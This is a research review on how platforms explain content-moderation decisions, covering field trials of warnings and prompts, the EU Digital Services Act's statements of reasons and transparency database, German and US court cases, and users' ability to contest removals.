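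Zhou and colleagues describe the model as linear regression in one place and logistic regression in another. If it's logistic, which fits the numbers better, a slope of 0.90 means that one more unit on the length scale multiplies the odds of resistance by about 2.5, and a slope of 0.19 multiplies them by 1.2. With the 0.90 slope, one more unit would raise the resistance score for harmful content from its average of 0.097 to about 0.21. A unit on the scale doesn't correspond to any particular number of words.

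Zhou and colleagues base an argument they call the "irony of effort" on the contrast between 0.90 and 0.19. They argue that a moderator who justifies a serious removal at length signals that the matter is grave, and that the user reacts against the pressure, as reactance theory predicts.

However, the study tested 480 such combinations of style, violation and score, and only 33 were significant after correction for the number of tests. This one was not. Its corrected p-value in the appendix is 0.10, above the 0.05 cut-off, although the main text treats it as significant. The equivalent contrast for low-quality posts (0.80 against 0.19) was significant after correction. Long messages are probably associated with more resistance. The effect may be worse for harmful content, but the evidence for that is only suggestive.

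The main text is also inconsistent with the appendix on whether wording can do any good in serious cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that harmful content is "stoppable but not easily changeable", meaning that messages can make people leave but not behave. As evidence, they report that emphatic, negative messages about the past were associated with more self-censorship for harmful content and had no significant effect on resistance. In the appendix, the association with self-censorship is not significant in the corrected test, but the associations with less resistance and more compliance are. Tentative criticism and emphatic appeals to be helpful were also significantly associated with less resistance and more compliance for harmful content in that test. These results suggest that wording matters a good deal in serious cases and that the researchers' conclusion is too pessimistic.

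These results are weak evidence of cause and effect. Moderators mostly send ready-made messages, so differences in wording are mostly differences between subreddits, and the bots' messages about harmful content come from only 302 subreddits. A subreddit that has fought persistent trolls for years may have written a long, stern notice because of them, and its users would then look resistant even if the notice were shortened.

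LIWC also counts kinds of words regardless of what the message says about the post. A template that begins "because we want everyone to feel welcome" scores as causal even if it doesn't mention what the user wrote. So Zhou and colleagues didn't test grounded explanations either, though their results are relevant to how to write them. The grounded explanation of the football comment is about 90 words long, and most of those words give reasons. If the results on length and causal reasoning both hold, a platform should keep the reason and cut everything else, perhaps by putting the definition and the rule behind a link.

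### Learning, withdrawal or evasion

The Greek football commenter shows why fewer removals can mean several different things. Suppose the platform removes "The *adelfí* missed again" and tells him that the word is an insult for gay men. Next time, he could write "My sister missed again", which is clear. He could give up commenting. Or, if he had meant the insult, he could keep using it with a digit in place of a letter. In all three cases, he would have no further removals on his record.

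Zhou and colleagues rightly count posts as well as removals, which separates the man who gives up from the other two. But they look only at whether people post, so they can't tell a user who withdrew from one the moderators banned. Records from a single subreddit have a similar gap, because a man who takes his jokes to a friendlier one seems to have gone quiet.

Whether withdrawal is a bad result depends on who withdraws. If a man who posts slurs stops posting, the people he insulted are better off, and a moderator might reasonably call that a success even though the man has learned nothing. But the platform loses a harmless user if it wrongly removes the post by the man who wrote about his sister and he stops posting. Both withdrawals affect the scores in the same way because neither Zhou and colleagues nor the other researchers checked whether the original removal was right.

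Evasion is harder to detect, because it leaves no removals to count when it succeeds. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha note that people often respond to moderation by working around it, especially when software searches for particular words. They cite research on Instagram communities that promote eating disorders, where users posted under misspelled tags such as "#thyghgapp". A user could also evade a rule by replacing slurs with hints, which account for far more of the hateful posts that filters miss than odd spellings do.

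Removals also depend on the moderators. After explaining a rule to someone, a moderator may watch that person more closely and remove content they would have missed before, which would make the explanation look useless. Or the moderator may consider the matter settled and stop looking.

A better study would count hateful posts, whether or not anyone removed them. Researchers could randomly sample each author's posts across the site from the months before and after the removal, and have people who don't know which authors got an explanation label them. They would need to include hate expressed through respelled words or hints, and to note who had been banned. Authors who had learned would post about as often as before, but with less hate. Labelling a few thousand posts would cost far less than collecting 11.8 million events, and would give better evidence of whether anyone had changed.

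## Field trials of messages sent without removing the post

Reddit's moderators removed a post before its author read their explanation. A stronger claim is that a message alone can achieve some of what removal does, by persuading people to soften a post, withdraw it or write less hate afterwards. Researchers have tested this on live platforms by randomly choosing who gets a message.

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that began in July 2020 and warned Twitter users who often posted hateful words that they could lose their accounts. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that Twitter showed people who were about to send an offensive reply. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit feature that shows people a subreddit's rule while they are writing a post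 that breaks it. For *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), Jahani, Kolic and colleagues paid for advertising on X to show friendly videos by Nigerian celebrities to people who had engaged with ethnic hate.

| Message | People in the trial | Result, compared with people who got no message | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension warning | 4,327 | Hateful share of tweets about 10% lower | One week, with no clear effect over a month |
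| Prompt to reconsider | 219,052 | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | Measured over six weeks, during which users increasingly ignored the prompt |
| Rule shown during writing | 97,616 | 13% fewer posts submitted, but 5.8% more that stayed up | Measured over 28 days with the feature switched on |
| Celebrity videos | 73,136 | 2.5% fewer hate posts | About 75% of the effect remained over the next four months |

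The effects on hateful and offensive posts are small. The average user in the suspension trial posted about eight tweets a day, and 7% of them contained a hateful term, or about four hateful tweets a week. A 10% cut therefore prevents roughly one hateful tweet for every two or three people warned.

### Fear of suspension or second thoughts

Yildirim and colleagues waited for Twitter to suspend accounts that had used hateful words, then picked followers of 27 of those accounts. The chosen followers had used such words in at least 3% of their own tweets. The researchers sent each person one public tweet from an account with about 100 followers. The tweet named the suspended account and warned the recipient that hateful language could get them suspended too.

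The researchers wrote six versions of the warning to find out what makes a threat work. The versions came in three pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker message about one factor: what the user would lose if suspended, the credibility of the threat, or the legitimacy of the warning. The stronger and weaker versions didn't clearly differ in any pair, and neither message about losses had a clear effect by itself, although the stronger one should have had more effect if fear made the warnings work. The version with the largest estimated effect acknowledged the user's "every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). It cut hateful language by 15% to 20%, though the estimates are too uncertain to rank it first with confidence.

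Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them. The control group got no tweet, so any unexpected message from a stranger might have worked.

Twitter's own prompt supports the idea of reflection, because it contained no threat. When someone pressed "Reply" on a message that the company's software rated as offensive, Twitter showed them the text and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. People who got the prompt sent 5.80 offensive replies each over the trial, against 6.20 in the control group, and the total number of replies didn't clearly change. They were also less likely to write more offensive replies later. The number of people who wrote a second one was 4.3% lower than in the control group, and the number who wrote a fifth was 12.9% lower. (The paper's discussion puts the last figure at 20%, but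 its table doesn't support that.)

Even this prompt did more than make users pause, since they could guess why Twitter had stopped them and might have feared a penalty. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested only one wording of the prompt. Their trial also doesn't show how people respond to a mistaken prompt, because human raters agreed that 95% of the flagged replies they checked were toxic. The Greek football commenter could not have learned from the prompt that the software had misread *adelfí*.

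### Milder posts and better disguises

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico compared 100 of the revised replies with their originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and three worse. In 23 cases, the user had made no meaningful change. If those 100 were typical of the revised replies, about 83% of prompted replies were sent in a form at least as offensive as the original.

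In 27 of the 100 revisions, the author abbreviated a swear word or disguised it, for example with asterisks. The researchers used Twitter's software to count offensive replies, so if the software missed some of the disguises, part of the 6.4% reduction came only from changes in spelling.

Post Guidance, the Reddit feature, may also have taught some people how to get past a filter. Among users who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had the feature than from those who didn't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people saw which word was forbidden and altered it until the software let the post through, leaving a human moderator to catch it. The feature had already discouraged some people from posting, so those who did post may not be comparable with the control group. Still, the result is evidence for the objection that hostile users learn from explanations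 too.

### What the reason adds

Post Guidance comes closest to giving users a specific reason. Moderators write each rule as a text pattern, such as a title that doesn't end in a question mark, and attach a message that appears when a draft breaks the rule. In the trial, users with the feature submitted 46,522 posts, and 21,995 were later removed. The control group submitted 53,500, and 30,232 were removed. The feature therefore prevented about 8,200 removals, and the posts written with it got more comments and upvotes.

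But many of the rules also stop the user from submitting the post. Someone who can't post without a question mark will add one whether or not the message explains why. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues don't report separate results for rules that block a post and rules that only display a message. Newcomers benefited about as much as people who already knew the subreddit, which suggests that the feature didn't work mainly by teaching people unfamiliar rules.

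The example rules concern matters such as length, links and requests for technical support. People usually do not mind adding a forgotten question mark, but someone who wants to insult a minority cannot as easily follow the rule and keep the point of the post.

*Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) lists at least three field experiments, on Reddit, Nextdoor and Facebook, in which telling users what behaviour the platform expected reduced rule-breaking or other harmful behaviour without a block or a threat. However, these messages stated general rules rather than explaining why a particular post broke them.

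*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the explanation alone. In an online survey experiment, 1,473 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on each false headline, and a third saw the same label with an explanation of how artificial intelligence and ordinary people's ratings had produced it.

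Epstein and colleagues measured the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. A plain label widened the gap by 0.135 points, and a label with an explanation widened it by 0.217. The explanation therefore increased the effect by about 60%, though the researchers describe it as roughly doubling. Under their model, there is an 11% probability that the explanation added nothing or did harm. People who saw the explanation didn't trust the label more.

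The comparison was also weaker than it looks because people in the plain-label group had read a statement about how the labelling system worked before they rated any headlines. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of repeating an explanation beside each headline. Afterwards, many people in that group remembered seeing labels with explanations.

Epstein and colleagues put the same explanation under every false headline, without telling readers what was false about each one. The equivalent for the football comment would be a note about how the moderation software was trained that didn't mention *adelfí*. Readers may also need a label more on a false claim than on an insult, unless the insult is an unfamiliar slur like those in the old catalogue records that *Don't Erase, Inform!* dealt with.

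### Replies written for one post

Counterspeech means answering hateful posts instead of removing them. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024) describes a field experiment that compared ready-made replies with replies that a language model tailored to each post. Some replies encouraged empathy, and others warned of the consequences of bad behaviour online. The ready-made warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies didn't and may have made things worse.

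This conflicts with the expectation that a more specific message works better. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cresci, 2024) had found that crowd workers rated tailored replies as more persuasive than generic ones. However, the crowd workers were judging replies to somebody else's post, and someone who wrote a hateful post may find a detailed reply to it more irritating. The tailored replies also weren't grounded explanations, since they aimed to create empathy or warn of consequences, not to show which words broke which rule.

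Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested three kinds of reply to xenophobic posts. The replies reduced the share of the posters' messages that were xenophobic over the next four weeks, and other users spread the original messages less. Asking posters to compare their own experience of being attacked online with what they had written seemed to work best, and simple disapproval less well, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. As with the suspension warnings, the evidence that a message helped is stronger than the evidence that its content mattered.

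### Less hate or less posting

The Nigerian trial has the longest follow-up, but its videos did not explain any decision about a post. Jahani and colleagues assigned users to see 42-second video adverts over 20 weeks, and the adverts reached just under half of those users. They estimate that hate posts fell by 5.5% among the users reached.

In the group assigned to the video adverts, hate posts fell by 2.5% and total posts by 4.6%. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, but there is no sign that hate became a smaller share of what people wrote. Perhaps people posted less because the adverts made X less enjoyable.

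The videos had no significant effect on the half of users whose posts were initially more hateful. On Twitter, by contrast, people who wrote many offensive replies were about as likely to cancel the first as people who wrote only one. People who often post offensive content may have been easier to reach while writing than through an advert.

Jahani and colleagues also found an effect closer to that of removal: the videos reduced the spread of hate posts that stayed online. They studied 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the videos, participants shared 2.9% fewer of its hate posts.

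### Hiding posts without a message

If messages affect users' behaviour, hiding posts without a message should change it less. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, in 2022, the platform hid offensive comments only after someone reported them, and views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software checked posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial found a change in how often people visited, how much they posted or how many offensive posts they wrote.

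Grüning and Katsaros think the missing notice explains this. They cite an earlier study of Facebook, in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely, while hiding it without a notice did not. But removal and hiding differ in more than the notice, and the Nextdoor trials can't show whether the notice matters. The trials randomly assigned people to see fewer offensive posts, not to have their own posts hidden. If someone in either group wrote an offensive post, Nextdoor would hide it from readers in the filtered group and show it to the others. The results therefore show that seeing less offensive content didn't make people behave better, but they provide little evidence about how a notice would affect authors.

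Offensive posts were also rare, making up about six in every 10,000 posts that members viewed before the second trial. Even a filter that removed nearly all of them therefore changed little for most people on Nextdoor.

### The people under attack

None of these trials measured what happened to the people the posts attacked. The suspension warnings arrived after the hateful tweets, and the researchers couldn't remove those tweets. Most of the replies that Twitter asked people to reconsider reached their targets with the abuse intact. In an earlier experiment, Americans rated warnings as fairer than bans for legal but abusive posts, but they weren't the people those posts insulted.

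The closest thing to a measure of harm is the share of replies that were offensive. It was 2.9% for tweets that Twitter had asked people to reconsider, compared with 3.1% for similar tweets in the control group. These figures include abuse aimed at the author or anyone else in the thread, but they don't show whether the target of the original tweet stopped reading, blocked the author or left Twitter.

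Grüning and Katsaros didn't measure members' well-being or their opinion of their neighbours, and acknowledge that filtering might affect either. An average across 100,000 people would also not show the experience of one gay man whose neighbour insults him every week. A trial that removed some insults and left others up with an explanation would be hard to justify ethically for direct attacks, but easier for ambiguous cases such as a joke between friends.

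## Explanations required by law, and what platforms provide

Twitter and Nextdoor could choose which users to message in their trials. In the European Union, a platform that takes down a post has to tell its author why. The duty comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that has covered the largest platforms since 2023 and the rest since February 2024. A company that breaks the act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*

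### When a platform owes its user a reason

The text published by the Council of the EU applies Article 17 to "hosting services", meaning companies that store what their users provide, from social networks to web hosts. They must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they do any of the following because a user's content is illegal or breaks their terms:

- remove the content, block access to it or show it to fewer people;
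- suspend, end or restrict payments to the user;
- suspend or end the service, in whole or in part;
- suspend or close the account.

The user must get the statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts, even if software made the whole decision. The act also covers shadowbanning. For example, when TikTok removes a video from the For You feed in the EU, it files a statement of reasons.

A platform does not have to give a statement of reasons when the content is deceptive bulk advertising, when the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, or when an authority ordered it to act against illegal content.

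Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a statement of reasons to the person whose content it restricts. The platform must also tell anyone who reports a post as illegal what it decided and how to challenge the decision, but its first reply doesn't have to give reasons. It doesn't owe other users an explanation. A platform that left a post fully visible and added an explanatory note beside it probably wouldn't owe a statement, because a note is not on the article's list of restrictions.

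### Two statements about the football comment

A statement of reasons must contain at least:

1. what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
2. the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether somebody had reported the content or the platform found it;
3. any use of automation to find the content or make the decision;
4. if it considers the content illegal, the law in question and why the content breaks it;
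5. if it considers the content a breach of its terms, the rule in question and why the content breaks it;
6. how the user can challenge the decision, through the platform's complaint system, an outside dispute body or a court.

The act also requires the information to be easy to understand, "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and detailed enough to give the user a reasonable chance to use the remedies in the sixth item. A practical test is whether the user could write a sensible complaint after reading it.

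Suppose a platform in Greece removes "The *adelfí* missed again". This invented statement would not comply:

> We removed your comment because it violated section 3.2 of our terms of service. We took this decision following our own investigations.

It names a rule and shows that nobody reported the comment. But it doesn't explain why the comment broke the rule, whether software was involved or how to complain. This one should comply:

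> We have permanently removed your comment "The *adelfí* missed again" throughout the EU. Our software flagged it, and a moderator made the decision. Nobody had reported it. The comment breaks our hate speech rule, which bans words that demean people for their sexual orientation. *Adelfí* can mean "sister" or "nun", but it is also an insult for gay men. We read it as the insult because the video shows a man missing a penalty. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, take the case to a certified dispute body, or go to court.

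The second statement complies even though the decision is wrong, because Article 17 governs how a platform explains a decision and doesn't require the decision to be correct.

It is harder to judge a statement that covers automation and complaints but gives only the name of the hate speech rule as the reason for removal. Article 17 doesn't require platforms to quote the offending words. Naming the rule may be specific enough for a post that calls a nationality the dirtiest people in the world, but not for one removed over the word *adelfí*. A platform that removes millions of posts a day could reply that nothing more is "reasonably possible", but that reply is weak if its software already identifies the word that triggered the removal.

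### Standard wording in the public database

Online platforms, apart from small companies, must also send their statements to a public database. In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, or about 21 million a day. Platforms reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The most common violation category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

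The totals are a poor measure of hate speech moderation because many of the statements come from shopping platforms. *Automated Transparency* (2024), by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, covers 131 million statements that 16 platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted 52% of them, often for problems such as promotional text over a product photo.

Kaushal and colleagues also read the only free-text field that is always compulsory, where platforms describe the facts behind the decision. The field allows thousands of characters, but in 98.5% of its statements TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts, each saying only that the item violated the terms of use. Every Facebook statement based on its terms cited "sections 3.2" of them as the ground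 for the decision. Facebook sent nearly 13 million statements in those ten days.

The shopping site AliExpress showed that platforms could give more detail. It told one seller, for example, that a product had the wrong brand name selected. The public record of that decision was more specific than the record for a user whom Facebook had accused of hate speech, although a wrong brand name is much easier to describe than a hateful joke.

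### How platforms classify hate speech

In the same ten days, TikTok cited "Hate Speech and Hateful Behaviors" as the ground for 8% of the statements based on its own rules, and Pinterest cited "Hateful activities" for 4.8% of its own. TikTok's figure may be too low, because another 26% of its statements cited only "Community Guidelines", which could include hate speech. An equivalent figure for Facebook can't be calculated from the ground it cited, because it always cited the same one.

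Platforms almost never describe the content they moderate as illegal. In the sample, 99.8% of all statements cited the platform's terms and 0.2% cited the law. The published percentages imply that TikTok removed or restricted roughly 1.8 million items as hate speech under its own rules and about 700 as illegal hate speech. The two groups need not overlap, but far more than 700 of the 1.8 million items probably broke some European country's law. A platform has little reason to check, because if it relies on its own rules, it doesn't have to explain the laws of 27 countries.

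The database also has fixed categories and optional keywords, which should make counting easier. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. For five of the eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which includes nudity, age limits and banned goods. Four platforms used no keywords. YouTube added one to about 83% of its statements, but it was always "other".

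None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content, which seriously limits research. The lower precision of *Explain the Flag* in Greek suggests that commenters in Greece might get worse decisions than commenters in Germany, but researchers can't use that field to check. Papaevangelou and Votta, who analysed 439 million statements from the same platforms between September 2023 and January 2024, also list the missing language data among the database's main limitations.

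One study found that platforms applied 99% of decisions in the same way across the whole European Economic Area. National hate speech laws differ, so this is consistent with companies enforcing a single set of their own rules. Automated decisions were faster and more uniform than manual ones, which were more often limited to particular countries.

### Automation, and figures that don't match

Article 17 entitles users to know about automation, but platforms describe it very differently. In the first 100 days, TikTok classed 92% of its decisions as fully automated, from detection to penalty, while X claimed to have used no automation. Facebook and Instagram reported that software found nearly all the content but that the decisions were only "partially" automated. Yet in the separate transparency reports that the act also requires, both said software removed more than 90% of the content by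 itself.

The Commission introduced standard templates for those transparency reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first batch of reports with 630 million statements from the second half of that year. The table shows how many times each platform said it had acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and the two columns should match.

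| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Some of the gap may be legitimate, because platforms don't have to provide statements for deceptive bulk advertising but may have counted those removals in their reports. This could explain much of the gap on YouTube, which gets a lot of spam. It is unlikely to account for all 20.87 million actions on X, whose public statements concerned only illegal content.

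The labels for automation had hardly improved. TikTok reported 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram still reported none, although their own reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual but said it had acted on almost every item the day it was posted, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci scored each platform's database records for timeliness, consistency and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook and Instagram got 4.29, and X got 1.00. X's transparency report got 4.67, among the best, so different teams may prepare the two. The scores measure the quality of the reporting, so a platform can do well on them while giving thousands of people the same reason.

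Researchers disagree about how useful the database is. Papaevangelou and Votta think that, despite its faults, it lets outsiders watch platforms in a way they couldn't before. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Big data, small answers*. They argue that even before anyone submits a record, the database's design prevents it from achieving its three official aims: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions, and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They also ran exploratory analyses of 3.52 billion statements from 20 months, and conclude that the EU should reconsider the aims as well as the design.

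The pessimists have the better case on hate speech, because the database doesn't include the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a platform was right to call a particular post hateful. It has exposed contradictions in what platforms say about themselves, which is useful to regulators.

### What the user saw

The database does not contain the full notices that people received. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three things that the public record leaves out: the moderated content, personal data and the user's options for challenging the decision. The public version of the compliant statement about the football comment would lose its last sentence and the quotation from the comment, and a cautious company might cut the explanation of *adelfí* too. Kaushal and colleagues come close to treating the public entries as the notices themselves when they argue that the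 stock phrases may not let users see which part of their content broke the rules.

A user may therefore have received a better explanation than the public record suggests. Haimson and colleagues found in an American survey that Facebook had told some users it removed their posts as hate speech. Facebook's public statements in Europe, however, cited only section 3.2. Similarly, the lack of public statements from X doesn't prove that its users received no explanation.

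Most users most likely get the name of a rule and some standard text, which is somewhat more than the database shows but much less than a grounded explanation. The platforms' statements to the Commission are supposed to include the facts and grounds behind each decision. If TikTok had been telling users which words it objected to, it could have included a version of that in its statements without naming anyone. Its public help pages don't promise such detail either.

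Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by asking a few thousand Europeans for the notices they have received, together with the posts, and checking each notice against the six items in Article 17. Analysing more of the billions of public records can't replace that check.

### Two hateful posts that a German court restored

Germany's Federal Court of Justice required Facebook to give reasons before the Digital Services Act existed. In August 2018, Facebook had removed two users' posts as hate speech and temporarily blocked their accounts. One post claimed that migrants could murder and rape in Germany and nobody cared. The other, about a video of a person from a migrant background refusing to cooperate with a policewoman, said such people could only murder and steal and would never work. Both users sued, and lower courts largely sided with Facebook.

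On 29 July 2021, the Federal Court ordered Facebook to put the posts back, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany's federal court declares Facebook's hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021). It accepted that Facebook could ban more speech than criminal law does. But German law voids standard contract terms that put customers at an unreasonable disadvantage, and the court weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It held that Facebook's terms had to promise the user three things:

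- notice of a removed post, at least afterwards, and of an account block in advance;
- the reason;
- a chance to respond, followed by a new decision.

The terms guaranteed none of these, so Facebook had no valid power to remove the posts. The court didn't need to decide whether they were hateful.

Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, notes that an earlier German law already gave users some of this protection, but only for certain kinds of illegal content. The rulings extended it to lawful posts that broke Facebook's rules, a category that includes a great deal of hate speech.

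The court went further than Article 17 by requiring a hearing before a platform blocks an account. Under Article 17, the statement of reasons can arrive on the day of the block, though another part of the act requires a warning before a platform suspends people who frequently post clearly illegal content. Facebook's lawyer called a hearing before a block "completely impractical", arguing that there were hundreds of cases a day and that each new insult encouraged like-minded people. That is a fair objection to hearings in advance, but it has little force against telling an author afterwards why a post was removed, which is all the court required for removals.

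Because Facebook hadn't given its users a proper procedure, both posts were restored, and migrants who had no part in the case had to put up with them again. Business Law Today counted about 50 reported German decisions on claims to restore posts or accounts. Most were brought by men over right-wing content that platforms had labelled hate speech, and the claimants often won. A platform that wants its hate speech removals to stand up in court therefore has an interest of its own in explaining them properly.

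### Florida, Texas and the First Amendment

Florida and Texas also passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain removals and restricted what they could take down. Politicians in both states accused the companies of silencing conservatives. Under Florida's law, a platform had seven days to send the user a "thorough rationale" and an account of how it had found the content, including any algorithms involved. A user who got no notice could sue for up to $100,000. The Texas law required less of platforms, which had to notify the user, explain the reason for the removal and allow an appeal.

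Trade associations for the platforms, led by NetChoice, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a state can generally make businesses disclose plain facts about their services unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome.

The platforms' first argument was about scale. YouTube removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. If one in a million of those removals had led to a successful claim for the maximum sum under Florida's law, YouTube would have owed $100 million. The requirement that explanations be "thorough" increased the risk, because no company could be sure it had written enough. Platforms could protect themselves by removing less, so a duty to explain might keep hate speech online.

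The platforms also argued that the state was forcing them to speak. A newspaper doesn't have to tell a reader why it rejected a letter, and the platforms said their own choices about what to publish were the same kind of editorial judgement. Deciding that a post is hateful is more contentious than listing a food's ingredients.

In 2022, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether states can require platforms to explain their moderation decisions. The Eleventh Circuit found Florida's rule probably unconstitutional because of the burden on platforms and the threat of huge damages. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas rule, reasoning that the platforms already did most of what it required and hadn't shown that doing more would chill their speech.

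In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments without deciding which court was right. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed like Facebook's main one. On explanations, the Court said only that judges must look at each kind of service and activity a law covers and ask whether the required disclosure unduly burdens expression there. Neither appeals court had done this, so the Court sent the cases back. Both laws stayed blocked in the meantime, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case to the trial court to establish the facts. The Supreme Court has yet to decide whether a state can require an explanation for every removal.

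A separate 2024 ruling strengthened the compelled-speech argument. The Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Telling a user which rule a post broke is less intrusive than reporting to the government on a contested subject, but a law requiring platforms to explain fully why a word is hateful would be closer to what the court objected to.

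The best evidence on how much these duties burden platforms comes from the EU. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Alito suggested that lower courts consider how platforms had coped with similar duties there. Platforms have managed the volume, with eight social networks filing 630 million statements in six months. Texas could cite that figure to show that giving a brief reason for each removal is feasible. It wouldn't help Florida much, because Florida's law requires a thorough rationale and the platforms reached that volume largely by repeating the same text, including one sentence used 13 million times in ten days.

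## Whether explanations help users contest a decision

EU law requires a statement of reasons to be detailed enough for the user to challenge the decision, but the user also needs somewhere to send the challenge and somebody to read it. After a man aimed a racist slur at her two young sons, Francie Latour, an American, repeated his words on Facebook to tell her friends what had happened. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, with a brief message that it violated the company's standards. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses the case, which the *Washington Post* reported, as an example of a common problem in which people who call out racism lose their posts for repeating it.

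Meta's current rules let people quote a slur to condemn it if their intention is clear, so someone in Latour's position today should be able to get the post back, which takes five steps.

| Step | What Latour would need | What an explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | A message that Facebook deleted the post | Nothing, since a bare notice is enough |
| Know the ground for it | The word and the rule that led to the deletion | Almost everything |
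| Have a channel | A working appeal form | A link and a deadline, if the form exists |
| Be heard by someone who can reverse it | A reviewer who reads her account and can restore the post | A definite point to argue about |
| Get an answer | The post back, or a reason for refusing | Nothing, unless the platform also explains the second decision |

Latour learned of the decision, but not whether Facebook objected to the slur, the swearing around it or something else. If the message had named the slur and the rule, she could have replied in one sentence that she was quoting a man who had insulted her children. That reply would have helped her only if she had a form to send it through and a reviewer to read it.

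People challenge government decisions through much the same steps, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe for Australia in *Designing for Contestation*. An official notifies the person, explains how to seek a review and, on request, provides a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons. The agency usually reviews the decision first, and an outside tribunal can then make a new one. Good practice also includes warning the person before an adverse decision and inviting a response, which is close to what the German court required Facebook to do before blocking an account.

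Many users never appeal. Lyons and colleagues report that in West's survey of moderated users, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 didn't know how, and a link and a deadline in the notice would help them. Others didn't think they would get a reply, and they may be right.

### Understanding a decision and proving it wrong

A person can understand a decision and still be unable to challenge it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but can't check the score or find out what would have changed it. In Stewart's view, researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on people who get no reason and neglected those who get a reason they can't test, who have nowhere to take their evidence, whose reviewer has no clear standards, or who win their challenge but see nothing corrected.

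Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained some evidence of how the system treated them won 101 of 109, while people who had none won 1 of 11. Stewart attributes much of this gap to selection and doesn't claim that evidence caused the wins. The coding may also have widened the gap. One researcher did all the coding, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do.

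In all six cases against platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence about the algorithm but lost, because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability over their users' content. Stewart acknowledges that six cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a better notice wouldn't have helped Latour much in court.

Stewart proposes that people should be able to submit altered versions of their case and see whether the result changes. Latour could have submitted her post without the slur, then with the slur and a clearer statement that she was quoting it. If the software flagged every version containing the word, she would have evidence that it ignored the context. But someone who enjoys using the slur could use the same tool to find a spelling the software doesn't flag. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could run the tests in high-risk areas,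 but hardly anyone would hire one over a Facebook post.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that two standard explanation methods, LIME and counterfactual explanations, are of limited value for contesting a decision. It distinguishes contesting from recourse, in which people accept that the decision was correct and find out what to change, such as paying off a loan before they apply again. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have altered the result, which is more useful for recourse.

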